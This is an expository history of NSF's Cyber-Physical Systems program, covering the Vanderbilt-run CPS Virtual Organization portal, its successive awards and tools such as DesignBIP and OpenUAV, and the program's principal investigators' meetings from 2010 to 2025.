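# The CPS Virtual Organization and the NSF Cyber-Physical Systems PI Meetings

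## Why NSF planned a research community along with its CPS grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US federal agency that funds research across most of science and engineering. In 2008 it opened a grant program for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are engineered systems in which computation and a physical process depend on each other. Along with the grants, NSF planned two ways to turn the recipients into a research community. One was a virtual organization, which Vanderbilt University runs and which became the web portal cps-vo.org. The other was a regular meeting of the program's principal investigators (PIs), the researchers who lead the funded projects. The program held fourteen PI meetings between 2010 and 2025.

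### A brake command that arrives late

A car with automatic braking is a cyber-physical system. A sensor detects an obstacle, software issues a braking command, the car's internal network carries it to the brakes, and the brakes act on the wheels. If the car is moving at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) and the command arrives 100 milliseconds late because another task was occupying the processor, the car travels 30 × 0.1 = 3 meters further before it starts to slow.

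Three meters can be enough to cause a collision. If the brakes slow the car by a steady 8 meters per second every second, stopping from 30 m/s takes 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 meters. If an obstacle is exactly that far ahead, a command that arrives on time stops the car just short of it. With the late command, the car is still moving at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) when it hits. Timing is therefore a safety property of the car, because a late command can cause a crash even if every calculation in the software was right.

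Neither a programmer nor a brake engineer can decide alone how much delay is acceptable. The acceptable delay depends on speed, tires and road, and the actual delay depends on what else the computer is doing. A third difficulty arises when a neural network recognizes the obstacle. The network is a learning-enabled component, which means its behavior comes from training on data. An engineer therefore has no written rule to check for how it tells a pedestrian from a shadow.

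The two professions had developed their methods separately. Control researchers, as the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) recounts, produced state space analysis, filtering, optimization and robust control, while computer scientists produced real-time computing techniques, compilers, embedded architectures and verification tools. In *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, the solicitation that opened the program, NSF traced this division to mathematics, since computer science builds on discrete mathematics while continuous mathematics dominates engineering. *Cyber-Physical Systems Initiative*, a set of slides by three NSF staff (Branicky, Gill and Midkiff, 2008), made the same contrast with a list of pairs, one of which set "sequences" against "time". A program specifies a sequence of steps but usually not how much time passes between them, whereas the equations for a moving car describe how its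 motion changes over time.

NSF described the problems this separation caused. Designers left wide safety margins to keep components from interfering with one another. Where price or performance ruled out such margins, they had trouble judging the effect of a design decision. Certification had grown to more than half of total system cost, and fear of side effects discouraged even small software changes to systems already in use. Without a theory that covered both halves, engineers had to rely on testing, which was becoming unmanageable as systems grew.

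### From workshop to solicitation, 2006 to 2008

NSF prepared the program over about two years. In October 2006 it sponsored a two-day workshop in Austin, Texas, chaired by Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University and Insup Lee of the University of Pennsylvania. The agenda, preserved in CPS-VO's *NSF Workshop on Cyber-Physical Systems*, listed speakers from General Motors, Ford and Microsoft Research. Three of the workshop's five working groups dealt with applications such as smart transportation, one with system infrastructure, and one with scientific foundations, theory and education.

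The subject then gained political support in August 2007, when the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology named eight priority areas for information technology research and placed computing systems connected with the physical world among the top four. NSF's own commitment grew more slowly. Wing (2008), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Research Charge*, listed an exploratory theme inside an existing program in fiscal 2007, a larger exploration in fiscal 2008, and, for fiscal 2009, a program still "under construction" that the computing and engineering directorates would run together.

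The CPS Summit, held in St. Louis in April 2008, was meant to "strongly influence" NSF's initiative for fiscal 2009, according to CPS-VO's *NSF CPS Meetings*. On April 24, Jeannette Wing, then head of the computing directorate, told the participants that NSF could use their report to shape the initiative. In addition to research problems, she asked them what "new modes of engagement" would break down the barriers between eighteen academic disciplines, from civil engineering to usability. She told them, "We are building a new CPS community," and asked them to think beyond the opportunity for their own fields that researchers usually see in new funding.

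The organizers planned the next day's sessions along the same lines. In the morning, participants discussed challenges within their existing research communities, and in the afternoon they discussed problems that cut across them. One afternoon group worked on the design of the research initiative. CPS-VO's *CPS Summit* lists the group's questions, including which "on-going participation and dissemination mechanisms" were essential to a successful program. NSF's solicitation, out by November, included two such mechanisms, the virtual organization and the PI meetings. The sequence suggests that the summit influenced the design, though NSF staff were among its sponsors and may well have already had the idea.

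The third event was an information day in Arlington, Virginia, on December 15, 2008. NSF staff explained the solicitation in the morning. The afternoon was a workshop called "Challenges for a CPS Community", so applicants were discussing the community ten weeks before the first proposals were due.

### What NSF 08-611 offered and required

NSF identifies its solicitations by number, and the first for the CPS program was NSF 08-611. It offered about $30 million for up to 40 awards in the first competition. Every research proposal had to address at least one of three themes:

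- Foundations meant theories, models and algorithms that treat the discrete and the continuous together. For the braking car, a result of this kind might tie the software's worst delay to the longest stopping distance.
- Methods and Tools meant programming languages, verification algorithms and design software. A language in which the programmer can state a deadline, with a checker that rejects code that might miss it, would belong here.
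- Components, Run-time Substrates, and Systems meant the hardware, operating systems and middleware underneath, and complete engineered systems built on them.

Small projects could receive grants of up to $200,000 a year for three years, Medium projects up to $500,000 a year for three years, and Large projects up to $1 million a year for five. Reviewers were to judge all proposals on how far they integrated the cyber and physical sides. Applicants evidently worried about this, since NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Solicitation Frequently Asked Questions* addressed whether a PI had to come from computer science and whether review panels would include people from both professions.

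NSF made the virtual organization a separate category of proposal, with a single award of up to $200,000 a year for up to five years. That yearly maximum was the same as for one Small project, and less than one percent of the money in the first competition. NSF expected to pay less than the maximum in the first year or two, and to review the grant annually.

For that sum, the winner was to foster exchange among PIs and their teams, share the projects' results and tools with engineers and scientists outside the program, and connect researchers with industry. NSF left the organization's form to the applicants, but suggested a website, tutorials, workshops, a consortium of small businesses and a collection of challenge problems from industry. This breadth fits the definition in another NSF solicitation of the same year, *Virtual Organizations as Sociotechnical Systems (VOSS)*, where a virtual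 organization is a group of people, possibly far apart, who work as a unit through shared computing infrastructure.

The link with industry was also the virtual organization's most direct way to influence what researchers studied. Under NSF 08-611, companies would use the organization to frame their problems and follow relevant projects. PIs would hear about those problems and, with NSF's encouragement, work with the companies on applications suited to testing the PIs' results. Companies had to cover their own time and expenses because the award could not pay them, so the plan depended on their finding the exchange worthwhile.

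NSF planned to host annual PI meetings that would bring together all funded CPS projects and people from government, industry and the wider research community. Each project had to budget travel for its representatives, including graduate students. Special award conditions required the designated representatives to attend the meetings and take part in collaborative activities with the virtual organization.

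NSF 08-611 does not mention machine learning. NSF did ask for systems that adapt to changing conditions and operate safely in "unpredictable and unstructured environments", and designers later turned to learning-enabled components for settings like those. But the obstacle NSF described was the gap between computation and physics, both of which people had designed or could write equations for.

### Helen Gill's account of the first year

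Helen Gill, a program director, was the computing directorate's contact for the CPS program. Before the first competition, Gill's *From Vision to Reality* (2008) had listed an "engineering/computer science disconnect" among the weaknesses of US engineering. On April 13, 2010, four months before the first PI meeting, Gill reported on the program's first year to a panel of European and American officials at CPS Week, a group of research conferences.

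The response had been far larger than NSF planned for. Gill (2010), in *CPS*, counted 642 proposals asking for $580 million. They represented 526 research projects, because collaborating universities could file separate proposals for the same project.

| Project size | Proposed | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 248 | 30 | about 12% |
| Medium | 249 | 26 | about 10% |
| Large | 29 | 2 | about 7% |

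The awards came to $45 million, of which $15.8 million was federal stimulus money. Without the stimulus, NSF would have spent nearly the $30 million it had announced. Gill attributed the large number of proposals to pent-up demand, heavy outreach and the stimulus. Vanderbilt won the award for the virtual organization. Janos Sztipanovits, a Vanderbilt professor, had served on the committees for both the 2006 workshop and the 2008 summit.

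Gill told the panel that the program was "Not merely a 'grants' program". Research was "stove-piped", with each discipline working separately, and results were stalling before they reached practical use. Funding alone could leave both problems in place, because researchers could relabel existing work. Gill said NSF did not want projects "recycled from a focused disciplinary research program" or "cyber merely appliquéd on physical", meaning a computer added to a machine that somebody else had already designed. NSF planned the PI meetings and the virtual organization to coordinate work across projects and with industry. Its staff would also assess the progress of the whole program as well as each grant.

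This is well supported as a description of intent, since the attendance condition and the Vanderbilt award were both in place. It came too early to describe results, because the funded researchers had not yet held a PI meeting and Gill mentioned extra money for teams that worked across projects only as a future possibility. The attendance condition also applied only to the 58 funded projects, so it did not tie the 468 that NSF had turned down to the community, though many of those presumably came from people with the same interests.

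The first PI meeting opened in Arlington on August 10, 2010. The agenda in CPS-VO's *2010 CPS PI Meeting* (2010) gave Gill and two colleagues from the engineering directorate ten minutes for a "charge" from NSF. NSF's CPS team had explained the meeting more fully in an earlier letter, CPS-VO's *Letter to PIs* (2010). The team called the meeting a "research community forum" and asked speakers to stress what their work contributed to cyber-physical systems in general, in addition to its value in medicine, transportation or energy. They were admitting other agencies and industry to "expand the base of support for this area" in line with the interest researchers had shown. The meetings were meant to bring disciplines together, but they also showed the field to potential sponsors, whom NSF had good reason to seek after a competition in which about nine in ten projects went unfunded.

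### How the next two solicitations treated the virtual organization

NSF posted the second solicitation, NSF 10-515, on December 11, 2009, as NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2009) records. The solicitation no longer invited proposals for the virtual organization because Vanderbilt already had the one award. NSF kept the rest of the community plan, including the aim of creating a new research community, the annual meetings, and the required travel budgets.

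The third, NSF 11-516, covered the 2011 competition and changed more. NSF again declined new proposals to run the virtual organization, but it now invited research that would "augment and amplify" it. NSF gave this research no separate proposal category or funding. Most concretely, it offered to consider supplements to existing grants for collaboration across projects, the incentive Gill had mentioned in April 2010. It also encouraged activities that contributed to the virtual organization.

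NSF also changed the grant requirements so that researchers would have to collaborate within projects. It dropped the Small category, which had made up more than half of the first year's awards. A Medium project now needed at least two PIs, and a Large one had to involve more than one university. Each project had to combine at least two of seven core issues and have people on the team who knew each of them. The seven were control, communications, real-time resource management, cybersecurity, embedded software, embedded hardware, and certification and assurance. Machine learning was not on the list, although at least one first-year award, a Berkeley project on steering "synthetic and cyborg insects", had learning in its title.

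## The CPS-VO portal: what it holds, how it works and who has used it

Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems runs the CPS Virtual Organization (CPS-VO) and introduced its portal at CPS Week in Chicago. According to the institute's *Vanderbilt launches global portal for cyber-physical systems research*, companies and government agencies could post problems there, and researchers could publish results, run experiments online and share teaching materials. The institute would maintain the site, and users would supply the content.

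### Finding one project's results

NSF gives every grant an award number, and the portal uses that number to group a project's results. Award 1521617, for example, paid for the second phase of the portal itself. Its project page, *Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization* (Sztipanovits, 2015), lists the lead PI, three co-PIs, four universities, the dates and an abstract. The page also links to three presentations, six posters, thirteen publications and a video.

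*A Design Studio for Modeling, Analyzing, and Generating Systems with BIP* (Mavridou, 2017), one of the posters, describes a modeling tool called DesignBIP. Anastasia Mavridou, then at Vanderbilt, uploaded the poster in November 2017. Its page has a Creative Commons license and a row of tags. Two of the tags are award numbers, several are subjects such as modeling and education, and others identify the 2017 PI meeting and the poster session. Each tag links to a list of everything else that carries it, so a reader can go from the poster to the rest of the project, the other posters from the meeting, or other work on modeling.

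Tags also serve as folders. CPS-VO's *Tutorial* gives the example of a cybersecurity research report, which a reader can find under "Document Type" and "Report" or under "Topics", "Foundations" and "Security". On a personal computer, the report would normally be stored in only one of those places. The method works only if uploaders choose their tags well. Only CPS-VO administrators could change the list of terms.

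For a published paper, the portal may hold a record that points to a copy elsewhere. The record for a 2018 paper on OpenUAV, a drone simulator from the same project, includes the abstract, the award number as a keyword, and a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's copy. Datasets became a priority later, under the award that began in 2021. At a 2024 tutorial in Hong Kong on making CPS data reproducible, CPS-VO presentations covered how to publish data on the portal and use data already there.

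### Groups, and the agencies that used them

Much of the portal's activity took place in groups, semi-independent sites with their own members, files and access rules. The Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *The Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization* (2012), a set of slides for an NSF review, listed what each group could have: a wiki, discussion forums, email announcements, a calendar, online meetings, file storage that kept earlier versions, and a search engine for the group's subject.

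Visitors without an account could only browse the public parts of the portal. Account holders could join groups, but needed approval from the site's managers before posting to the shared repository or calendar. Inside a group, any member could upload files, announce events and write wiki pages. Moderators edited that content, and group managers controlled membership. A group could admit anyone, require approval, or accept only people its manager invited or added.

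These rules suited events, because organizers could plan in a private group and publish the agenda and proceedings in a public one. CPS-VO staff kept templates for common cases. *Active Resources on the CPS Virtual Organization* (vanBuskirk, 2016) describes a workshop template with a registration form and a research-project template with a wiki, either of which staff could copy to make a new group. By 2023, CPS-VO also listed event-planning groups for other parts of NSF, such as a private group for a robotics PI meeting.

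Other agencies used the portal too. The Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *CPS-VO* (2016) reported groups from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy, the Federal Highway Administration and the Department of Defense. The closest partner was the Science of Security community, researchers working on scientific foundations for cybersecurity with NSA support. The 2012 slides already used this community's files and search engine as examples. The community later had its own virtual organization, and the agenda in CPS-VO's *2018 CPS and SoS VO Review Meeting* (2018) shows the same Vanderbilt staff reporting to NSF on both portals. The Institute for Software Integrated Systems named the NSA and the defense research agency DARPA on its project page as sponsors alongside NSF.

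### Four awards and two gaps

NSF has supported the portal through four successive awards to Vanderbilt.

| Award | Dates | Leader | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0931632 | March 2010 to August 2016 | Chris vanBuskirk | Build the portal and a research community around it |
| 1521617 | October 2015 to September 2020 | Janos Sztipanovits | Let people run research tools through the portal |
| 2151500 | October 2021 to October 2024 | Jonathan Sprinkle | Share data and make results easier to reproduce |
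| 2534626 | June 2026 to May 2029 | Jonathan Sprinkle | Keep the portal running, improve search, and serve a second community |

Vanderbilt announced the first award as a five-year, $1 million grant, the most that NSF's 2008 solicitation allowed. NSF award data put the total cost at $3,230,068, or about $500,000 a year, without a breakdown. Supplements for additional services or contributions from the other agencies may account for the increase. According to CPS-VO's *CPS:VO*, the award's aims included international collaboration as well as the three tasks NSF had set in 2008.

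CPS-VO's pages for the second and third awards do not state amounts. By the time of the third award, hundreds of researchers in the growing program had produced tools, datasets and teaching materials over a decade. The award was meant to help them archive this work so that others could use and check it, according to CPS-VO's *Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization*. Sprinkle had been an NSF program director from 2017 to 2019 and had worked on the CPS program, among others.

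The fourth award, described in the National Science Foundation's *Virtual Organizations for Cyber-Physical Systems and Smart and Connected Communities*, provides $1 million over almost three years, or about $340,000 a year. The award must also support Smart and Connected Communities, an NSF program in which researchers work with cities and towns on problems such as public transport. Vanderbilt was already running that program's virtual organization by early 2024 (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt hosts national meeting on smart technology for community enhancement*, 2024). The new plans include AI-assisted search, easier uploading and better access to old material. The NSF abstract includes tools among the things that researchers should be able to find and reuse, but it does not repeat the second award's goal of having people work on the portal itself.

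The fourth award started about nineteen months after the listed end of the third, and the public descriptions of the two awards do not show how the portal was funded in between. NSF separately funded the Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *2025 NSF Cyber-Physical Systems Principal Investigators' Meeting*, including work on the meeting's website. It also added a supplement to the third award for the institute's *High Confidence Software and Systems Coordination Support*, which concerned a neighboring research community. Neither was for running the whole portal.

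An extension of the third award is a plausible explanation, since NSF often gives grant holders more time without more money. The listed dates leave a similar one-year gap after the second award, and in November 2021 the CPS-VO held a single meeting to review the portal's second phase and kick off its third (CPS-VO, 2021). That timing suggests the second phase ran past its listed end.

### The plan for a "destination for doing"

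In 2015 Sztipanovits proposed to turn the portal from a passive repository into a "destination for doing". Researchers would still download papers and slides, and would also run one another's tools in a web browser. The proposal called these tools and their accompanying models and testbeds "active resources".

VanBuskirk explained that a research team could contribute a tool by sending CPS-VO a description of a sample experiment, a specification of the computers it needed, a list of the settings a user could change, and scripts to start, stop and clean up after a run. The tool could then run on a dedicated server, in a commercial cloud, or in a temporary container on Vanderbilt's own cloud. Teams often restricted what a tool could do so that a newcomer could concentrate on one problem. One such tool let users study cyberattacks on particular arrangements of a traffic network.

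The most developed active resources were design studios, each a web-based set of linked modeling, simulation and analysis tools for one kind of system. CPS-VO's *Design Studios* listed ten, all built on the modeling platform WebGME. For example, GridLAB-D simulated electricity distribution, and DeepForge let users assemble a neural network visually, train it on a remote machine, and record every version so that they could repeat an experiment.

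Design studios were only loosely connected to the portal. According to WebGME's documentation, developers set up their own server and give CPS-VO an encryption key. When a user follows the link from the studio's group, the portal uses the key to pass along the user's identity, so users can log in to the studio with their portal account. Users didn't have to install software, but a studio was available only as long as somebody maintained its server.

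### DesignBIP, step by step

DesignBIP is a graphical editor for BIP (Behavior-Interaction-Priority), a framework that engineers have used for robot controllers and satellite software. BIP models keep each component's behavior separate from the rules for how components act together. Mavridou, Sifakis and Sztipanovits built the editor and described it in *DesignBIP* (2018). Before that, engineers wrote BIP models as plain text without an editor.

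Suppose two programs in a car share a network link and must never use it at the same time. DesignBIP's library contains a pattern for this, with several "processes" and one "manager" for the shared resource. An engineer draws each process as a diagram with two states, idle and using the link, and two transitions between them, acquire and release. The manager has matching transitions between free and taken. The engineer then draws connectors, which specify that a process can acquire the link only if the manager makes its own acquire transition at the same moment. Releasing works the same way.

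The engineer draws each type of component once and sets the number of copies. This keeps the diagram small but can leave the wiring ambiguous, so DesignBIP checks that the diagram allows exactly one arrangement. For each kind of transition, let n be the number of components that have it, m the number of those components that each connector joins, and d the number of connectors attached to each component. The diagram then specifies n × d / m connectors. With two processes and one manager, this gives 2 × 1 / 1 = 2 on the process side and 1 × 2 / 1 = 2 on the manager side. Two different connectors are possible, since either process can pair with the only manager. All three numbers are equal, so there is only one way to wire the system.

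With two managers, and one connector from each process to one of them, the diagram would still require two connectors, but four would be possible, so the first process might belong to either manager. Mavridou and colleagues proved that the arrangement is unique exactly when m is no larger than n and the number of connectors required equals the number possible, for every kind of transition involved. When a model fails the check, the developer gets an error message with a link to the faulty part of the diagram. DesignBIP also catches simpler mistakes, such as a component without a starting state.

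If the model passes, DesignBIP generates Java code for the components' behavior and an XML file for the connections. The developer writes the Java code that each component runs at each transition. The JavaBIP engine then runs the system in a repeating cycle. Each component reports which transitions are possible from its current state. The engine works out which combinations the connectors allow, picks one, and notifies the components involved, which carry it out.

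At the start of the example, either process can acquire the link. If the engine picks the first process, the manager moves to the "taken" state and can only release. The second process is ready to acquire, but no connector lets it do so without the manager, so it has to wait. The developer can replay the run afterwards, with each transition highlighted on the diagram.

DesignBIP therefore let engineers catch some errors during design, when they are easier to fix than in testing, but left others for them to find. The pattern prevents simultaneous use but does not limit how long the second program waits, and a long wait delayed the brake command in the earlier car example. The Java that developers add can also contain mistakes. Mavridou and colleagues left for future work the task of integrating verification tools, which could check further properties automatically.

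### Drones, competitions and a verification catalog

The second award also paid for a drone testbed. Short battery life and safety precautions make outdoor drone tests slow and expensive, and many simulators need a powerful computer. In *OpenUAV*, Schmittle, Lukina and colleagues (2018) combined existing open-source software in containers so that students could run simulations in the cloud. They demonstrated the testbed by steering one drone around obstacles and by testing an algorithm that keeps a swarm in formation.

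Student competitions were meant to show what such tools could do. The first, a 2016 pilot sponsored by Microsoft Research, was for undergraduates from Vanderbilt, Arizona, UCLA and the University of Pennsylvania. The students designed drones for a mission and then tested them in the real world. A competition at Arizona the following year used the CAT Vehicle, a car for research on automated driving.

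CPS-VO's *2018 CPS Challenge* (2018) describes a competition that used OpenUAV. The organizers asked teams to find a drone that had come down in a large field and bring it back. They admitted ten teams to the simulation stage, where each had to demonstrate search and recovery with at least two simulated drones, and then chose six for three days of flying in Arizona. Finding the lost drone was worth 30 points, recovering it 40, releasing it 20, and landing at base 10. A team that took manual control during a task lost half its points for that task. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University won, and Halmstad University in Sweden came second. Neither university was a partner in the award, so the tools had attracted at least a few users from outside the institutions that built them.

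Another team, at UCLA, assembled a repository of verification tools, programs that check whether a model of a system can ever reach an unsafe state. Marcus Lucas of UCLA reported on the repository's status at NSF's 2018 review and named benchmarks as the next step. The agenda in CPS-VO's *2020 CPS and SoS VO Review Meeting* (2020) included sessions on "lessons learned" from both the repository and the competitions, as the second award neared its listed end.

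### The 2023 move and the tools that remain

CPS-VO later moved to a new site and kept the old one as a read-only archive dated September 29, 2023. Much of the old record, including project pages, meeting agendas and files, remains readable in the archive, and some of it also appears on the new site. Mavridou's 2017 poster, for example, kept its tags, license and upload date. But readers now have two sites to search, and nobody can correct or extend the archived pages.

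The effect on tools is less clear. On the new site, *Welcome to the Verification Tool Library* lists the same ten design studios as the archive, including DeepForge and DesignBIP (listed as BIP Design Studio). OpenUAV is not among them, though its developers published the code on GitHub.

A tool listed on the portal may not run. CPS-VO's *BIP Design Studio* tells visitors to log in before launching the tool, which suggests that CPS-VO intended it to keep working after the move. On CPS-VO's *ROSMOD Home*, the page for a studio that helps developers write robot software, the old site's launch commands appear as raw text. They evidently no longer work, though the server behind them may still be running. DesignBIP was put on the portal to spare users the work of installing it, but its code is also on GitHub, so a determined user could install it without the portal.

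### Members and readers

The portal had 2,047 users on November 26, 2012. Sztipanovits counted about 10,000 members and 200 groups on October 1, 2015, and the institute's slides of October 31, 2016 listed more than 11,000 members and about 210 groups. The 2016 count appears to be the latest made public, although usage figures were on the agenda for NSF's reviews in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021.

While membership grew, the reported amount of material fell from about 20,000 webpages and 24,000 files in the 2015 statement to "over" 12,000 webpages and 18,000 files in the 2016 slides. Neither document includes an explanation. CPS-VO may have removed duplicates or changed what it counted, for example by leaving out private groups. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how much researchers were contributing.

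The membership figures also do not measure active use. An account stays in the total even if its owner never returns, and some people may have opened one for a single workshop. Members who came through the security community or another agency may have had little to do with NSF's CPS program. But anyone could read public pages without an account, so the figures leave out some of the portal's readers.

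Page views give a rough measure of how much the portal was used. The archived page for the second award shows 1,779 reads and ranks the project 169th among 804 CPS projects by reads of all related items. If the count stopped when the site became an archive, that is about four reads a week over eight years. The archived page for the first award, *CPS:VO*, shows 3,190 reads and a rank of 22nd. If the ranking is based on these totals, most projects had few readers on the portal. The figures do not separate researchers from passing visitors or show how many readers used what they found. Downloads are a somewhat better measure of use, and the *Open UAV* poster (Das, 2017) was downloaded 104 times.

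## The PI meetings and their influence on research agendas

Every CPS project had to send someone to the PI meetings, whereas grant holders could largely ignore the portal. *2025 CPS PI Meeting* (2025), CPS-VO's guide for participants in the fourteenth meeting, required at least one PI or co-PI from each active project to attend both days in full. This requirement applied every year until the grant ended, including any no-cost extension. A PI who could not go had to name a substitute. One person could represent several projects, and additional team members went on a waitlist.

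Attendees paid no registration fee. NSF had told projects from the start to budget for travel, and it gave Vanderbilt separate grants to organize the meetings. The Institute for Software Integrated Systems told PIs that they had to log in to a CPS-VO account to register in 2025. If earlier years had the same rule, the meetings account for some of the portal's growth in membership.

### The program of March 2025

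The 2025 meeting took place on March 13 and 14 in Vanderbilt's student center in Nashville. CPS-VO's *Program Agenda* (2025) lists three hour-long keynotes. Gregor Veble Mikić of Joby Aviation spoke about electric aircraft, Steven Thomson of the US Department of Agriculture about getting farms to adopt cyber-physical systems, and Bhaskar Krishnamachari of the University of Southern California about decentralized computing. Each day also had an hour-long panel for the whole meeting, with four panelists and a moderator. One panel was about AI and the other about digital twins, which are virtual copies of physical objects, kept up to date with sensor data.

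Only five projects got a talk of about half an hour, under the title "Impactful CPS Projects". Every active project had to submit a poster, and the organizers expected more than 200. Half the projects answered questions at their posters on Thursday afternoon and half on Friday morning. PIs also had to record a 90-second "lightning talk", which the organizers put online before the meeting. In 2018 PIs had given these talks on stage, which took more than three hours of a two-day program.

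The organizers had room for fourteen optional demonstrations, each with a table and a monitor, and the places were filled by late January. For the 2018 meeting, TV Worldwide's *Please Save the Dates for the Ninth Annual* (2018) had asked for demonstrations that people outside the field could appreciate. NSF had a practical interest in such material, and the 2025 guide warned PIs that the agency might use their posters, talks and videos in testimony to Congress, or to justify or expand the program.

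The mini-workshops were the part of the program meant for new research topics. Five ran in parallel for 90 minutes on Thursday, so each participant could attend only one. They covered agriculture, digital twins, resilience, open problems in AI, and human-in-the-loop systems. The agriculture organizers planned four 15-minute talks followed by discussion, while the resilience organizers planned a 10-minute introduction, a 40-minute panel, and 40 minutes in small groups.

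PIs could comment on the topics through the registration form. Their influence was probably modest because the guide already described all five workshops, though the organizers of one promised to adjust its discussion tables to the interests people expressed. All but the resilience workshop also had an organizer from the meeting's program committee of five researchers. The process was more open in 2018, when researchers could answer a call for mini-workshop proposals, due six weeks before the meeting, and the organizers chose seven topics.

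### Dates, places and attendance

| Meeting | Dates | Place | Attendance, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 10–12, 2010 | Arlington, Virginia | more than 170 |
| 2 | August 1–2, 2011 | National Harbor, Maryland | |
| 3 | October 3–5, 2012 | National Harbor, Maryland | |
| 4 | October 17–18, 2013 | Arlington, Virginia | |
| 5 | November 6–7, 2014 | Arlington, Virginia | |
| 6 | November 16–17, 2015 | Arlington, Virginia | |
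| 7 | October 31–November 1, 2016 | Arlington, Virginia | |
| 8 | November 13–14, 2017 | Alexandria, Virginia | |
| 9 | November 15–16, 2018 | Alexandria, Virginia | more than 400 expected |
| 10 | November 21–22, 2019 | Arlington, Virginia | |
| 11 | June 2–4, 2021 | Online | |
| 12 | November 8–9, 2022 | Arlington, Virginia | 245 |
| 13 | March 20–21, 2024 | Nashville, Tennessee | 276 |
| 14 | March 13–14, 2025 | Nashville, Tennessee | 247 |

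The CPS-VO's list of meetings dates the 2018 meeting to Monday, November 14, and Tuesday, November 15, but November 14 was a Wednesday that year. The printed program, NSF's *Ninth Annual Cyber-Physical Systems Principal Investigators' Meeting* (2018), gives the dates as November 15 and 16. The mistake may have come from the 2017 entry, since that meeting began on a Monday.

According to Vanderbilt University's *2022 Cyber-Physical Systems Principal Investigators' Meeting*, the pandemic was the main reason that there was no meeting in 2020 and that the 2021 meeting was online. The meeting after November 2022 was held in March 2024, so there was none in 2023. The 2024 meeting was the first outside the Washington area and the first on a campus. Vanderbilt University's *2024 Cyber Physical Systems (CPS) Principal Investigators (PI) Meeting* cites cost control as a key reason for the move.

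Attendance later fell well below the 400 or more that NSF expected in 2018, but not necessarily because researchers lost interest. In 2022 the organizers limited the number of PIs for the first time, to 300. The poster counts also do not show how many projects were not represented. Vanderbilt listed 345 grants for 2024 and collected 162 posters, but universities working on one project often hold separate grants and could submit a joint poster.

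By 2025, attendees at the PI meetings were overwhelmingly university researchers, despite NSF's early hopes of drawing in industry and other agencies. In 2022, 222 of the 245 attendees were PIs or co-PIs. Vanderbilt counted eight government attendees in 2024. Of the 278 people in CPS-VO's *2025 CPS PI Meeting Registrants/Attendees*, only two, a General Motors researcher and the keynote speaker from Joby, gave a company as their sole affiliation.

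### From the sector workshops to the 2014 meeting

Besides the PI meetings, NSF sponsored national workshops in 2013 and 2014 on cyber-physical systems in energy, medicine and transportation. Participants in the energy workshop discussed how to monitor, control and protect future energy infrastructure. The medical workshop was meant to identify research that could lead to new instruments and treatments. At the transportation workshop, people from companies, laboratories, universities and government assessed the state of the field and its future directions.

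The November 2014 PI meeting included briefings on all three workshops, followed by a working lunch with presentations from some of the program's projects. Funded researchers therefore heard about the workshops directly. It is much harder to establish what they or NSF did with the results. In June 2026, CPS-VO still listed the three workshop reports as "forthcoming", though some may have appeared elsewhere. CPS-VO's descriptions of the workshops mention no resulting solicitation or grant.

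The sectors were already on the agenda before the workshops of 2013 and 2014. The first PI meeting, in 2010, covered foundations, transportation, health and medicine, and energy, according to a report in Grantome, a database of research grants. The next two meetings had sessions on the same sectors. CPS-VO's *CPS Workshops by Topic* also lists a transportation workshop from 2008, an energy workshop from 2009 and a series on medical devices that began in 2004. The workshops of 2013 and 2014 may still have changed which questions researchers asked within each sector.

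CPS-VO credited two workshops held before the first PI meeting with influencing funding. It said that the report of a 2007 workshop on high-confidence systems had "helped to shape national research investments", and that a 2009 workshop on security had helped the Department of Homeland Security make investment decisions and research plans. The CPS-VO site promotes the field, so these descriptions are weak evidence of how much the workshops mattered. Still, the results of both workshops could reach an agency without a PI meeting.

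### The resilience workshop of 2025

The resilience mini-workshop started from a February 2024 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which presented a strategy for making critical infrastructure more resilient. A resilient system keeps working through an attack, a fault or a natural disaster, perhaps at reduced performance, and then recovers. According to CPS-VO's *Mini-Workshops*, the organizers drew on the report's call to identify "grand challenges" and create a national research agenda.

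Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech and Saurabh Bagchi of Purdue organized the session. They asked where research was still needed, rather than wider use of existing solutions. They were especially interested in systems with many old components, which engineers cannot redesign from scratch. A water utility, for example, may have to protect controllers that predate modern security practice. The organizers also asked how to measure resilience and whether anyone could guarantee it.

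NSF's next solicitation, NSF 25-543, came out four months later, on July 25, 2025. In the accompanying program description, *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)*, NSF includes "infrastructure resilience" among its areas of interest and asks for research on systems that keep operating under attack or failure. The mini-workshop took place early enough to have had some influence, but there are simpler explanations. NSF could have read the advisers' report itself, and it had funded research on resilience for years. CPS-VO's *Lightning Talks* for the 2019 PI meeting included one by Yasser Shoukry and P.S. Krishnaprasad on "Resilient-by-Cognition" systems and another by Saurabh Amin on the resilient design of infrastructure networks.

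The 2025 program also made it difficult for the session's conclusions to reach people who had not attended it, because the agenda included no time for reporting back to the whole meeting. In 2018 NSF had set aside 45 minutes for the mini-workshops to do so, and TV Worldwide's recordings of the 2022 meeting include a similar session. CPS-VO's page for the resilience session links to an online form for the small-group discussion but not to a report.

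### NSF's hand in the agenda

The topics of the sector workshops and the resilience session were on a government agenda before they came up at a PI meeting, so these cases are not evidence that the meetings were a source of NSF's research agenda. NSF staff also had considerable control over the program. In 2018, NSF program directors invited the keynote speakers, panelists and lightning-talk presenters, and led most of the plenary sessions. Near the end of that meeting, researchers could question NSF and Department of Agriculture officials in a session called "Ask a PM/PD Anything".

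Researchers had more freedom in the mini-workshops. University teams organized five of the seven in 2018, on agriculture, digital twins, edge computing, autonomy, and security and privacy. NSF staff organized one on moving research into practical use, which the program had offered extra support for over five years. Sztipanovits organized the other, a tutorial on how to publish tools through the portal.

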